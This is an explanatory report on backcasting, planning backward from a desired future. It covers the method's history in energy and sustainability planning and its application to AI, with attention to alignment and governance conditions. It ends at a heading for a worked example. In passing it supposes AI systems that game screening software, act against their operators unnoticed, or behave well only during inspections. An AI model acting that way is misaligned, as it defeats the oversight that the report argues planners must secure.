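# Backcasting: planning backward from a desired future, and its use on AI

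## What backcasting is and where it came from

Backcasting is a way of planning in which people first decide what future they want and then work backward to what that future requires. Travellers do this without calling it backcasting. Someone who has to be at a departure gate by nine in the morning allows an hour for the airport and fifty minutes for the train, so she has to catch the 7.10, so she packs the night before. She has worked out what has to happen if she is to catch the plane, which is different from predicting that she will catch it. If the first train of the day leaves at half past seven, she finds out that she needs a taxi or a later flight.

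Planners reason the same way about energy systems, cities and whole economies, but over decades instead of hours, and a few groups now do so about artificial intelligence (AI). They choose an end state, meaning a desired future with a date, such as a region that runs entirely on renewable energy in 2050, and work backward to the conditions and steps it requires. This method is called backcasting. In *Futures under glass* (1990), the Canadian researcher John Robinson proposed it for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. In statistics, the word instead means estimating unknown past values from later data.

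### Likely, possible and desirable futures

Futures researchers often sort their work by whether it deals with likely, possible or desirable futures. In *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), Börjeson and colleagues reorganized these categories around what the user of a scenario needs to know. A user who wants to know what will happen needs a forecast, which starts from the present and estimates what is likely. A user who wants to know what can happen needs exploratory scenarios, which describe futures that could come about whether or not anyone wants them. Backcasting belongs to the third category, which Börjeson and colleagues call normative because it begins from a goal, and it serves users who already have a target and want to know how to reach it.

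Suppose an electricity company is planning for 2050. Its forecaster uses population, prices and past consumption to estimate demand, with a range around the estimate. Its scenario team writes several sharply different futures, such as one with very cheap batteries and another with a long trade war, and checks which investments would make sense in all of them. Its backcaster starts from a 2050 grid that burns no fossil fuel, works out what must be in place by 2040 to make that possible, and then what the company must order in 2030. Kok and colleagues (2011) reduce the contrast between exploratory scenarios and backcasts to the vantage point and the role of values.

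Backcasting and forecasting mix in practice. A backcast of a region's energy supply will usually contain a forecast of demand, because the planner needs to know how far the present course would miss the target. The two can also reach the same result. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) note in *Consolidating backcasting* that a forecast may describe a future that people want. They also cite an older scheme by the futures researcher Roy Amara, in which some desirable futures are neither likely nor possible. A hopeful scenario may therefore describe a future that cannot be reached, and one good reason to work backward is to find that out early.

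Readers can eventually check a forecast against what happened; if demand in 2050 is half what the forecaster predicted, the forecaster was wrong. A backcast sets out what the fossil-free grid would require without predicting that it will arrive, so readers have to judge the reasoning: whether the conditions are enough, whether any is missing, and whether people could meet them by the date. A backcast may also change the odds of its own end state. *Backcasting* (2026), a plain-language account on the Blog of the APA for the American Philosophical Association's readers, notes that a scenario becomes likelier when enough people work toward it. Forecasts can have the same effect unintentionally, and backcasting arose from a complaint of that kind.

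### The quarrel over energy forecasts

In October 1976, three years after the oil embargo, the physicist Amory Lovins published an article in *Foreign Affairs* on the direction of American energy policy. *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976) compared two fifty-year paths. The "hard path" continued recent policy, meeting ever-growing consumption with more coal, offshore and Arctic oil, and nuclear power. By 2000 it would require 450 to 800 reactors, 500 to 800 very large coal-fired power stations and at least a thousand new coal mines. The "soft path" combined much more efficient use of energy with renewable sources, and used fossil fuels sparingly during the transition to renewables.

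Lovins objected partly to the cost of the official energy programme for 1976 to 1985, which would exceed a trillion dollars and raise the energy sector's share of the country's net private investment from a quarter to about three-quarters. The more lasting objection was to the forecasts that made such a programme look necessary. Lovins complained that as recently as 1972, the Federal Power Commission and the Department of the Interior had projected energy demand without allowing for conservation or for people buying less as prices rise. In 1973 the Chase Manhattan Bank had assumed that the economy already used energy about as efficiently as it could. Officials took the resulting growth as given, planned supply to match it, and held prices down with subsidies so that nothing would slow it. Lovins described this as turning a trend into a destiny by self-fulfilling prophecy.

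This criticism combines two complaints. The first is that forecasts left out prices and conservation, which better forecasting can fix. Lovins cited forecasters who were already doing so. In June 1976 the Institute for Energy Analysis at Oak Ridge put American demand in 2000 at 101 to 126 quads (quadrillion British thermal units), while most official projections ran from 130 to 170. The second, deeper complaint applies even to good forecasts. If demand in 2000 depends largely on what governments decide now about building codes, electricity prices and power stations, then governments cannot use a demand forecast to make those decisions, because the forecast itself depends on them, and someone must first say what the energy system is for.

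A table that the magazine Rain printed a few years later gives some idea of how far the forecasts moved with opinion. It sorts estimates of American demand in 2000 under joking, partisan headings that run from "beyond the pale" through "heresy" and "conventional wisdom" to "superstition". In 1972 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, estimated 140 quads, which counted as heresy. The federal energy research agency had adopted that figure by 1974, and the electricity industry had by 1976, when the table listed it as superstition.

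Lovins planned the soft path in the other direction. It "works backward from a strategic goal", he wrote, and so reveals a course that nobody would find by adding one power station at a time. The goal was an economy that would run almost entirely on renewable energy by about 2025. Renewable technologies had to be well established before oil and gas ran short, but they would take decades to spread. In the meantime the country would need transitional technologies, chiefly cleaner ways of burning coal on a modest scale. These would be enough only if total demand stayed low, at around 95 quads in 2000. To keep it that low, the country had to get roughly twice as much useful work from each unit of energy by shortly after the turn of the century.

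Lovins thought the engineering for that doubling already existed and paid for itself. The present obstacles were more than 3,000 conflicting and often obsolete building codes, electricity tariffs that rewarded heavy use, and the fact that builders pay for insulation while buyers collect the savings. The article proposes remedies for several of these, such as letting utilities lend householders the price of a solar heater and recover it from their fuel savings. Lovins called his figures "only indicative and illustrative".

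*Soft vs hard energy paths* collected ten essays criticizing Lovins's soft path, including "The Road Not Taken--and Wisely So". Lovins's institute later wrote that American energy use had come close to the 1976 graph, though the country still relied heavily on fossil fuels (RMI, 2012).

Robinson named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982), six years after the article. He reviewed the soft-path studies and described their common approach, in which the analyst sets policy goals and then determines how to meet them. Robinson credited Lovins, who had spoken of "backwards-looking analysis", according to *Back to the Future* (2014) by Damsø, Christensen and Kjær. They also trace a related idea to Erich Jantsch, who in 1967 distinguished exploratory forecasting from normative forecasting, in which a goal sets the course of technology, as the Moon landing did for the Apollo programme. Robinson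 proposed backcasting as a way to compare several energy futures by how feasible each was and what each would cost a society, and he warned against treating the results as blueprints.

### From energy to sustainability, and from analysts to the public

Through the 1980s the method spread beyond energy. The Brundtland Report, which a United Nations commission published in 1987, made sustainable development a common aim of governments. Backward planning suits this aim because people can describe the state they want long before they know how to get there. Planners began to backcast water supply and transport. Swedish researchers were particularly interested, and one of them, Karl Dreborg, wrote the article that later authors cite most often on when the method is worth using.

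Dreborg's *Essence of Backcasting* (1996) lists five circumstances that favour backcasting: the problem is complex and persistent, it calls for major change, dominant trends are part of it, markets leave out some of the costs (such as the harm exhaust fumes do to people who never bought the petrol), and the horizon is long enough to leave room for deliberate choice. For example, a transport ministry that forecasts more cars and builds more roads will usually get more cars, which makes its forecast look sound. If it instead starts from a future city with clean air and short journeys, it has to ask what would break the trend. Dreborg added that people's sense of what is possible can itself be the obstacle, because it comes from those same trends.

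Much planning therefore needs no backcast. Kishita and colleagues describe a version of the method in which the analyst sets a goal, then checks whether ordinary measures would reach it without changing the structure of society. If they would, the analyst stops there and makes a plan. AI easily meets most of Dreborg's circumstances, but it is doubtful that the time horizon is long enough. People planning for AI can't safely assume they have the fifty years that Lovins could count on.

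Dreborg also held that backcasting is better understood as a general approach than as a method, and it has remained loosely defined. *Transition Scenarios via Backcasting*, a later review of practice, observes that most of the literature recommends choosing a preferred future and working back from it, but gives few specifics on how to build the path in between. This gap is serious because the path contains the conditions that must be met to reach that future.

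In the early 1990s, researchers in the Netherlands, Sweden and Canada began to involve companies, public-interest groups and citizens in backcasting. They did so partly because people who help describe a future are more likely to act on it, and partly on the democratic principle that analysts alone should not decide which future is desirable. This participatory backcasting is now common, and governments recommend it to their own staff. New Zealand's guide for policy officials, DPMC's *Futures Thinking Backcasting*, presents the method as a workshop in which participants describe a future and then identify what would help or hinder it. Kishita and colleagues counted 753 papers from 1973 to 2022 that used the word "backcasting" in their title, abstract or keywords.

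### What a condition is

A precondition, or condition, is something that must hold for a given path to lead to the end state. Damsø and colleagues worked one out for Zealand, a Danish region of 17 municipalities. Their end state was an energy supply that came entirely from renewable sources within the region by 2050. They projected that, on the present course, demand would almost double, from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050. The region's own renewable resources could supply 129, leaving it 58 petajoules short of the end state.

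Efficiency measures could in principle cut Zealand's demand from 187 petajoules to 75, a saving of 112. To reach the fixed end state, the region must achieve at least 58 petajoules of that saving, and more in practice, because energy is lost when a plant turns straw into gas or gas into electricity. A forecast of 187 petajoules alone would have led the region to look for more supply, whereas comparing that demand with the end state showed that savings were essential.

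The condition is specific to this path and end state. Damsø and colleagues had ruled out imported biomass because growing it might cause damaging land-use changes elsewhere. Allowing imports would reduce the savings needed, and a later date might make them easier to achieve. The savings also depended on municipalities, utilities and state agencies, any of which might have other plans, because the region of Zealand had no significant formal authority over energy.

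Claims about AI seldom state what would have to be done for them to come true. "AI will cure disease" is a prediction that listeners can't act on or check in advance. Reworded as "AI can cure disease if these things are done", it becomes a conditional claim whose value depends on the conditions listed. These might include medical records that researchers can use without exposing patients, enough hospitals to run the trials, AI systems that reliably do what the researchers ask, and a way to get the cures to people who cannot pay for them. A health minister could act on most of these conditions, and a sceptic could say which of them look hopeless.

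A promise with enough vague conditions can never be proved wrong, because whenever it fails, some condition will have gone unmet. Energy forecasters took up "if-then" statements as energy became a political fight, according to Michael Kraus, who traced the history of such forecasts for an international research institute near Vienna. These forecasters pick a condition, such as a higher oil price, and calculate the result, while a backcaster fixes the result and looks for conditions that would lead to it. The backcaster's search is attractive because it can turn up conditions nobody thought to mention, but it can also stop too soon, and an incomplete list looks much like a complete one. In either case, the safeguard is to state each condition precisely enough that an outsider could tell whether it holds.

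### Alignment, governance and existential hope

Almost any serious account of a good future with AI includes two conditions. One is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and being able to tell that they do. For example, a system that searches for new drugs might learn to propose molecules that score well in the screening software but do nothing for patients, and its developers would not know until the clinical trials failed. Such a mistake may be harder to detect and reverse in more capable systems, which act on their own for long stretches.

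The other is AI governance, the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that direct how AI is built and used. Examples include a law that requires outside testing before release, a treaty between rival states, and a company's own promise to halt work on a model that fails a safety test. Like Lovins's building codes, governance conditions are dull to describe and depend on people with conflicting interests, so a writer imagining a bright future is tempted to skip them.

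Much of the writing about bright futures with AI takes its vocabulary from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), a short paper by the Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. Philosophers already used "existential risk" for the chance of an event that would destroy most of the future's expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord used "eucatastrophe", J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a story, for an event after which the future is worth far more than anyone had reason to expect. Existential hope is the chance of such an event or, more loosely, the idea that the future may turn out far better than expected.

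The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that has promoted emerging technologies since the 1980s, named its Existential Hope program after the phrase. The program encourages people to imagine good futures in detail and to ask what would lead to them. Existential hope doesn't require an explanation of how the turn for the better would happen. Backcasting is supposed to supply one, and with it a more guarded attitude called conditional optimism, the view that a good outcome is attainable if people take specified steps.

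The rest of this report is about whether working backward from a good future with AI makes conditions such as alignment and governance harder to leave out. There is some reason to expect that it does, since a planner who has to explain how the world got from today to a year in which AI systems run hospitals safely must at some point explain why the hospitals trusted them. But the method doesn't require a good explanation. The planner may write "by 2032, researchers solved alignment" and move on to the next date. Even conditions the planner has worked out carefully can be lost later, when a journalist, a minister or the planner's own press office describes the good future without mentioning them.

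## Choosing and describing the end state

A group can also overlook a condition before it starts working backward, because the description of the future already assumes it. The people running a backcast have to decide what form the end state takes, whether to write more than one, what date to give it and who chooses it. Each decision affects which conditions the group finds later.

### Numbers, pictures and principles

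A numerical target is the most exact kind of end state. In the mid-1990s several members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, concluded that their policies were unlikely to make transport sustainable, partly because nobody had defined sustainable transport. *Environmentally Sustainable Transport (EST)* (Wiederkehr, Gilbert and colleagues, 2004) describes the project that followed, in which national teams worked backward from a transport system in 2030 that met six criteria. Transport could emit at most 20 to 50 per cent of the carbon dioxide it had emitted in 1990, depending on the country, and at most 10 per cent of the nitrogen oxides and of the volatile organic compounds (such as fuel fumes). Fine particles had to fall by 55 to 99 per cent. Outdoor traffic noise had to stay below about 55 decibels by day and 45 at night.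 The last criterion, land use, had no number because the project's members did not yet know how to set one.

The carbon target was derived in steps that readers can dispute separately. Climate scientists had estimated that the world would have to cut its emissions by 50 to 70 per cent to hold carbon dioxide in the air near its level at the time. To leave developing countries room to grow, the project asked OECD countries for cuts of 80 per cent or more. It also assumed that transport would cut its emissions by the same percentage as every other sector, as Geurs and Hayashi note in their introduction to a journal issue on the project. The global figure has scientific support, but the OECD countries' share depends on a view of fairness, and equal cuts for all sectors were probably just the simplest assumption.

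The Dutch team's targets were demanding. Geurs and van Wee (2004), in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, projected that on existing trends Dutch transport would emit 59 per cent more carbon dioxide in 2030 than in 1990, whereas the target was 80 per cent less. They contrast this target with the Kyoto Protocol's 6 per cent cut over about twenty years, which was already a compromise with economic interests. The OECD project set its targets by environmental need and looked at the costs afterwards. That order suits a backcast, because a target that negotiators have already softened hides the conflict the exercise should reveal.

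A numerical target gives little idea of how people would live, however. Each national team wrote three scenarios that met the same targets, one through technology alone, one through changes in travel alone and one through a mixture. Compared with existing trends, people in the Dutch mixed scenario drive half as much and fly about three-quarters less. Many voters might support the target but hate living that way. Numerical targets also favour whatever people already know how to measure. A group planning for AI can easily set a target for hospital waiting times, but it will struggle to measure whether a diagnostic system pursues what its users intend, and may leave alignment out for that reason alone.

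A full picture of a society shows the daily life that numbers omit. Karel Mulder, who taught backcasting at Delft, told students in lecture slides (2010) that clear visions guide people strongly, and gave the Moon landing as the example. A full picture also helps a group notice where parts of the future conflict. If AI reads all of a hospital's scans, for instance, the group has to explain how young radiologists learn to check it.

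The Alliance for Strategic Sustainable Development's *Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development (FSSD)* gives the usual objections to describing the end state as a picture of the future. Large groups find it hard to agree on a detailed picture of the distant future. Fixing details early may tie planners to technology that becomes outdated. Plans that start from different pictures are hard to compare. Most seriously, it is hard to tell whether the pictured society is sustainable, because even an attractive, consistent description may be of a society that is using up the resources it depends on.

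Planners can avoid some of this by starting from principles that any acceptable future must meet. Holmberg and Robèrt (2000), in *Backcasting - a framework for strategic planning*, recommended this approach, which they developed with the Natural Step, a non-profit organisation that began in Sweden. Its principles are known as the system conditions. In the wording of Robèrt, Broman and Basile (2013), in *Analyzing the Concept of Planetary Boundaries from a Strategic Sustainability Perspective*, they amount to the following. In a sustainable society, nature does not face a systematic increase in:

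1. concentrations of substances from the Earth's crust, such as fossil carbon and metals;
2. concentrations of substances that society produces, such as nitrogen compounds and chemicals that disrupt hormones;
3. physical degradation, such as overfishing and the large-scale clearing of forests.

The fourth condition is that people do not live in circumstances that systematically undermine their ability to meet their needs, such as the abuse of political or economic power.

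Robèrt and colleagues explain that the principles came from asking through which basic mechanisms people destroy the natural and social system they depend on, and then putting a "not" in front of each answer. They say that each principle must be necessary and that together the principles must be sufficient. The principles should also be general enough to make sense to everyone involved, concrete enough to guide a decision, and distinct from one another. Natural Step Canada compares a picture of the future to the picture on the lid of a jigsaw puzzle, and principles to the rules of checkmate. Many arrangements of the pieces would win a chess game, so a player doesn't plan for one in particular.

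The appliance maker Electrolux used the second condition when it had to stop using CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. The standard replacements, related chemicals called HCFCs, did less damage but also persist in nature, so they failed the condition. A company that adopted them could expect to pay for another changeover later. Electrolux could rule them out without calculating how much of them the atmosphere would tolerate.

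The weakness of principles is that they provide no test for when someone has broken them. Robèrt and colleagues concede that their conditions include no way to measure when emissions exceed what nature can absorb. The social condition is vaguer still. *The Social Dimension of Strategic Sustainable Development* found the social side of the framework relatively undeveloped and proposed five principles to replace it, which *A Sustainability Lighthouse* lists as health, influence, competence, impartiality and meaning-making. These are also vague enough that an employer and a union could both endorse all five in the middle of a strike.

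The method of inserting a "not" is also worth using for AI. A group can ask how AI might ruin the future it wants. For example, systems might come to act against their operators' intentions without anyone noticing, or a few people might use AI to put themselves beyond the reach of courts and elections. The group can then negate each answer to get a principle for testing any future it describes. The best form for most AI exercises is probably a short description checked against a handful of principles, with numbers for anything that can be counted.

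### One end state or several

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, built a conference around one imagined world. Its *Augmented Intelligence Summit* page argues that people who mentally commit to a specific future become more creative and better at spotting which variables matter. A single end state also saves time, which groups usually have little of.

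A group may mistake the first future it thought of for the only good one. DPMC tells New Zealand's officials to explore a range of futures in a separate exercise first, because otherwise the future they choose may differ little from the present. Comparing futures can also change what people want, and the US National Academies suggest that exploring alternatives may help a society learn what it ought to want. According to *Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026), backcasters have become more open to pursuing several directions at once.

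Using several end states is most useful when they have different goals. The OECD project's three scenarios shared their targets, so they could show different routes but couldn't test whether the targets were right. An AI exercise might instead give one group a 2040 in which very general AI systems run much of the economy, and another a 2040 in which governments stopped their development and people rely on tool AI. Tool AI is capable AI that people direct and that does not pursue aims of its own. If both groups conclude that inspectors need access to the largest data centres, a government can start arranging that access without deciding which future is better. A condition that only one group needs, such as a worldwide limit on the size of AI systems, gives some idea of what people would have to accept if they chose that future.

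### The date

Process Arts quotes a definition that puts the end points of energy backcasts 25 to 50 years ahead. One reason for looking so far ahead is that equipment wears out slowly, and renewing a country's whole stock of vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft takes at least 15 to 30 years. Planners also have to design railways and housing long before construction, and families and firms take even longer to move nearby. The Dutch transport study began in 1996, and Geurs and van Wee say its analysis for 2030 would also hold for 2040 or 2050, but not for a much earlier date. Geurs and Hayashi call even 2030 very ambitious for some of the criteria.

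AI backcasts often look only 10 to 20 years ahead, which leaves planners less they can change and less time to correct mistakes. Over forty years, a planner can treat almost everything as changeable, because most of today's cars, power stations and office-holders will be gone. After ten years, many of today's judges, regulators, statutes and power lines will still be in place, so the group has to plan around them and the backcast starts to look like an ordinary project plan. If a testing law turns out badly in its fourth year, a forty-year plan leaves time to fix it, but in a ten-year plan the fix may come too late for the AI systems it was meant for.

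A short horizon is hardest on governance conditions, because developers replace their AI models within months while legislatures and courts work at much the same speed as before. Moving the end state to a later year only partly helps. A transport ministry can choose its own deadline, but human control of an AI system has to work from the day someone switches the system on. If the end state is set in 2045 and forecasters expect such systems in 2030, control has to work by 2030. A careful group therefore writes down two dates, one for the end state and one for the arrival of the capability that worries it.

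### Who chooses

Sustainability Methods' *Visioning & Backcasting*, an entry in an online handbook of research methods, treats what is desirable as a matter for cultural, social and political negotiation. Critics of chosen futures can go further and argue that whoever writes the end state puts their own politics into it, and that working backward then makes those preferences look like necessities. For example, once a ministry has adopted a future with nuclear-powered data centres, licensing the reactors by 2030 looks like a necessity, though it follows from the ministry's choice of future.

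This objection is largely right, and it applies to targets and principles as well as to pictures. The OECD's carbon figure contains a judgement about what rich countries owe poor ones. Natural Step Canada presents its principles as science-based and acceptable to everyone, a claim that is more plausible for heavy metals than for the abuse of political power. John Robinson, who named backcasting, and Maggs make a related complaint about planetary boundaries, a set of scientific limits on how far people can safely alter the Earth. They think the approach ignores people's part in creating the picture of the world that confronts them.

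Planners who avoid choosing a future still make political choices. The energy officials Lovins criticized had preferences too, but presented them as forecasts. In a backcast, the authors at least state their preference in the first paragraph, where opponents can find it, provided they also sign their names and say who had no part in the writing.

Bringing in more people is the obvious remedy, but it can make the end state vague. Pong Leung, a sustainability adviser who worked with Canada's Energy Futures Lab, asked how to combine the hopes of forty people into clear statements that did not feel watered down and generic. It may be more honest to write two rival end states, each with named authors, than one that everybody can sign.

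### Writing a condition in, or leaving it to be derived

For AI, the most important choice is whether to stipulate conditions such as human control or have the group derive them. If the author writes "AI stays under human control" into the end state, control is a stipulated condition, and the group assumes it from the outset without explaining how it came about. The author can instead make control a derived condition by describing results that would be hard to get without it. The group then has to discover, by working backward, that it needs control, and explain what brings it about.

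Here is a short end state with the condition stipulated:

> In 2040, AI systems that remain under human control diagnose patients, order drugs and schedule operations in every public hospital in the country. People live three years longer than they did in 2026.

And here is the same future with the condition left to be derived:

> In 2040, AI systems diagnose patients, order drugs and schedule operations in every public hospital in the country. People live three years longer than they did in 2026. Any ward can overrule its system or switch it off without harming patients. When a system starts to go wrong, inspectors who do not work for its developer usually find out before a patient does.

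A group that receives the first version will probably ask sensible questions about how doctors spend their time, whether rural hospitals got the same systems, and who pays for three more years of pensions. But nobody has a reason to ask why the systems follow instructions, because the first sentence takes that as given, and a participant who brings it up will seem to be avoiding the exercise.

With the second version, the group can hardly avoid the subject. A ward that has relied on AI for ten years can switch it off only if some of its staff can still diagnose and schedule without it, so the hospital must have kept training them and paying for the spare capacity. The inspectors need access to the systems, tests that would catch a system that behaves well only during inspections, and the power to make a hospital stop using a product it has already bought. The group has to say when parliament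 granted that power and why the developers failed to block it. It may well have no answer about the tests, in which case it can record them as a research problem.

Even the second version assumes a lot, including that the country still has public hospitals. Every end state has to assume something, or the group couldn't start planning. A useful rule is to avoid assuming whatever people most doubt. A pensions ministry that wants to know what longer lives would cost can reasonably assume that the AI works, provided it labels the assumption. But it can't then cite its own exercise as evidence that a future with well-controlled AI is achievable.

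Human control is among the things people doubt. In 2025 the computer scientist David Duvenaud helped organize a workshop on life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields as people do. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports his view that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events in which such a world respects human interests. An end state that stipulates human control therefore skips a part of the path that specialists have not been able to work out.

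### The example of Earth 2045

Before the Future of Life Institute's March 2019 summit in California, participants received *Introduction to Earth 2045*, a description of the summit's imagined world. In this world, AGI exists but "has been carefully managed" so that no single AI agent far exceeds human intelligence. People control large collections of AI services, which keep the peace among American, European and Chinese spheres of influence. The three powers' systems hold a monopoly on nuclear weapons and stop anyone else from building a rival superintelligence. The brief describes these as assumptions, not predictions or necessarily goals.

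The brief gives some idea of why the AI is manageable. The AI's services are separate modules that people or other modules call on as tools, partly to prevent one opaque intelligence from developing drives at odds with human wellbeing. The brief describes this finished design but not how rival companies and governments came to adopt it when a less restricted system might have earned them more.

The brief's timeline doesn't fill the gap either. Its most developed thread is a scheme in which companies sign a Windfall Clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits, and a trust shares the proceeds among everyone on Earth. Seven entries follow this scheme from the first signature in 2023 to a trust worth a fifth of world output in 2044. The timeline has much less on control. A European research centre demonstrates a high-level AI system in 2030, NATO's treaty gains provisions on such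 systems in 2035, and the three powers announce a joint treaty in 2041. The timeline leaves out how anyone made the 2030 system controllable and who was checking it during the five years before the NATO provisions.

FLI called the timeline extremely incomplete and asked participants to fill it in. *AIS Program* (Gronlund, 2019) lists an exercise for about fifteen small groups that included the question "How did we get there", followed by a session in which some teams attacked Earth 2045 and others defended it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell opened the first full day with a talk on how advanced AI could go wrong, so some participants may have discussed control at length. But each small group had a particular subject, and the programme's examples are neuroethics, democratic processes, economic justice, education, healthcare and manufacturing. A group working on schools in 2045 could complete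 its task without considering why the AI was under control.

### Signs of a weak end state

An organiser can catch many problems by reading the draft before the group meets. One sign of trouble is a list of good things that nobody could oppose. "AI benefits all of humanity" rules out almost nothing, because no government or company would plan for the opposite. "Every country can inspect the largest AI systems" is better, because several governments and most of the companies would object.

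Another warning sign is a draft in which nobody loses. The Dutch transport scenario does have losers. Airlines carry far fewer passengers than they would on existing trends, and low-income households pay about 9 per cent more for fuel, while fuel costs for high-income households more than double. Readers can tell from these figures who will fight the plan, and the group can ask what it would take to persuade or outvote them. If the draft names no losers, the group will probably overlook the conditions needed to deal with opposition.

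The draft also needs a date. Without one, any condition can be met eventually, and nobody has to start on it this year.

The easiest fault to miss in a description of the end state is the use of an adjective to describe safety. "Safe", "trustworthy", "aligned" and "responsible" each present a condition as a quality that the AI simply has. The organiser can replace the adjective with a sentence in which a person does something, such as an inspector testing a system or a minister withdrawing a licence. If nobody can write that sentence, the description of the end state is incomplete.

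Earth 2045 does well on most of these points. It has a date and many losers, including workers who have lost their jobs and victims of AI-assisted attacks, and many readers would object to three powers sharing a monopoly on force. Its weakness is the vague phrase "carefully managed". The brief also mentions verifiable agreements among the three powers. A stronger draft would have started with an example of those agreements in practice, such as Chinese inspectors inside an American data centre, and asked participants how the inspectors came to be allowed in.

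## Working backward from the end state to its conditions

Once a group has chosen an end state and a date for it, it asks what must already be true for each part to hold, and then asks the same about every answer. Doctors can prescribe a new drug in 2040 only if a regulator has approved it. The regulator will want results from patients, so somebody must have run a trial, and the trial needed hospitals with enough staff. The group stops when it reaches something people already have or could start on now.

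### The published steps

Robinson set out a procedure in six steps in 1990. An electricity company that wants a grid without fossil fuel by 2050 would follow them roughly like this:

1. **Determine the objectives.** The company's analysts decide what the study is for, how much it covers and how many scenarios to write. This gives them a brief.
2. **Specify goals, constraints and targets.** They fix the end state and the limits on how to reach it, such as no new dams.
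3. **Describe the present system.** They make an inventory of power stations, lines, fuels and customers.
4. **Specify the outside variables.** They write down what the scenario depends on but the company can't control, such as population and the world price of solar panels.
5. **Undertake the scenario analysis.** They work out what the grid looks like in 2050 and at points in between, and revise the scenario until its parts fit together physically.
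6. **Undertake the impact analysis.** They estimate the social, economic and environmental consequences, compare them with the goals, and go back to earlier steps if the two conflict.

The analysts first derive conditions in the scenario analysis. They might find that the 2050 grid has to survive two windless weeks in winter, so builders must start on a large storage site by 2040. The constraints and outside variables are also conditions, but the analysts have stipulated them rather than derived them.

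The list of outside variables therefore needs careful scrutiny. A group planning for AI can assume alignment just by writing "AI systems do what their operators intend" there, next to population growth. This may be reasonable for a hospital, which can't align a model it buys from someone else. It is harder to justify for a government or an AI developer, which has more influence over alignment.

Robinson's steps leave open who sets the goals, and they give outsiders no particular role. In 2006 the Dutch researchers Jaco Quist and Philip Vergragt proposed a five-step version for participatory backcasting. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2007) pair each step with what it produces:

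| Step | Product |
|---|---|
| Strategic problem orientation | An analysis of the present problem |
| Normative future image | A vision, which serves as the end state |
| Backcasting | An answer to the question "What is necessary?" |
| Elaboration and analysis | An action agenda |
| Embedding and implementation | Follow-up |

Conditions first appear in the third step, which is also called backcasting. Kishita and colleagues explain that participants do a what-how-who analysis in this step, asking what has to change, how it could change and who would have to change it. If the change is that inspectors can examine hospital AI, the "how" might be a statute and the "who" a parliament. People easily agree on a condition that has no "who" and then easily forget it. The changes need not be technical. The TU Delft slides use the example of a future in which new protein foods have replaced much of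 today's meat, and the changes include consumer acceptance and a different position for meat.

A group can go through all these steps without working backward. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006) point out in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* that some groups sketch the path forward from the present with the end point in mind. People who plan forward tend to ask what would help, and they produce a long list of uncontroversial measures, such as more research funding, better data and public education. People who work backward ask what the end state would fail without, which usually gives them a shorter list that is more likely to include something a powerful organisation would resist.

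### Necessary, sufficient and helpful

A condition is necessary if the end state cannot hold without it. A set of conditions is sufficient if together they guarantee the end state. A condition is merely helpful if the end state could hold without it but would be less likely, cost more or come later.

A traveller who has to be at a departure gate by nine needs a valid passport if she is flying abroad. Packing the night before is helpful but not necessary. The 7.10 train is harder to classify because it is necessary for only one path. She needs it if she goes by rail, but not if a neighbour drives her.

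Planners often confuse conditions that are necessary for one path with conditions that are necessary for every path, partly because the evidence for them looks alike. To show that a condition is necessary for one path, a group has to work out that path and see where it would break. Showing that it is necessary for every path requires ruling out all the paths that omit it, including those nobody has thought of. Most backcasts examine between one and three paths, so they can support statements such as "if we go this way, we need a storage site by 2040", but people tend to forget the "if we go this way".

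Arithmetic sometimes supports the stronger claim that a condition is necessary. Zealand's planners ruled out energy from outside the region, so no path could use more than the 129 petajoules a year available from the region's own renewables. Claims about institutions almost never have this kind of support. A group may have good reasons to think that only a treaty would stop an arms race, but it cannot prove that nothing else would.

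A little notation makes the logic easier to handle. Suppose an end state E follows when A and B both hold, together with either C or D:

E follows from A and B and (C or D).

There are two minimal sets of conditions sufficient for E, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. Only A and B belong to both, so only they are necessary for E as far as the group knows. C is necessary only for the first route. If someone discovers a third route, say {A, F}, B drops off the list of necessary conditions. A new route can shorten that list but never lengthen it. The list grows only when someone notices that a set thought to be sufficient was missing a condition.

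### The condition tree and the deletion test

A condition tree is a diagram of this logic. The group writes the end state at the top and its conditions underneath, and marks each fork "all of these" or "any of these". It then splits each condition in the same way until the lowest entries are things somebody could do or check. Kishita and colleagues list logic trees among the tools of backcasting. In one of their examples, researchers and citizens in a Japanese municipality used a logic tree to develop a vision of a 75 per cent cut in carbon dioxide by 2050.

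They also mention a study that combined backcasting with fault tree analysis. Engineers start a fault tree from a failure, such as an aircraft losing its brakes, and work down to the combinations of faults that would cause it. Anyone with a condition tree can easily turn it into a fault tree by negating every entry and swapping "all" and "any". If E requires A, B and one of C or D, then E fails if A fails, if B fails, or if C and D both fail. A and B are single points of failure, so a group with little time should look at them first.

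The group should first check whether the conditions on the tree are enough to produce the end state. It supposes that they all hold and tries to tell a believable story in which the end state fails anyway. Each such story points to a missing condition. The group then sorts the conditions with the deletion test, supposing that one of them never comes about and asking whether the end state still follows. This test makes sense only if the end state follows from the full set.

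If the group strikes out a condition and the end state still follows, the condition was only helpful, or something else on the tree can serve the same purpose. If the end state no longer follows, the group looks for a replacement. If it finds one, it draws an "any of these" fork. Otherwise, it should write "no alternative found", with the date and the names of the people who looked. This is more accurate than "essential" and encourages others to look too.

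One way groups can misuse the test is to remove conditions from the tree only one at a time. A hospital with a mains supply and a generator can lose either and still have power, so a group might wrongly conclude that it needs neither. When conditions back each other up, the group has to remove them together as well as one at a time.

The other is to word a condition so broadly that it always passes, such as "AI development goes well", which gives nobody anything to do. A condition like "Parliament passes an AI inspection act in 2031" is specific enough to act on, but it almost certainly has alternatives. Decision analysts deal with a similar problem by arranging objectives in a hierarchy. Wilson and colleagues describe achieving a means in such a hierarchy as progress toward an end, but not the end itself. On a condition tree, the group can put the broad function ("someone outside the company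 can stop it") on the upper level and the specific mechanisms below it as alternatives.

### A worked example: cancer in 2040

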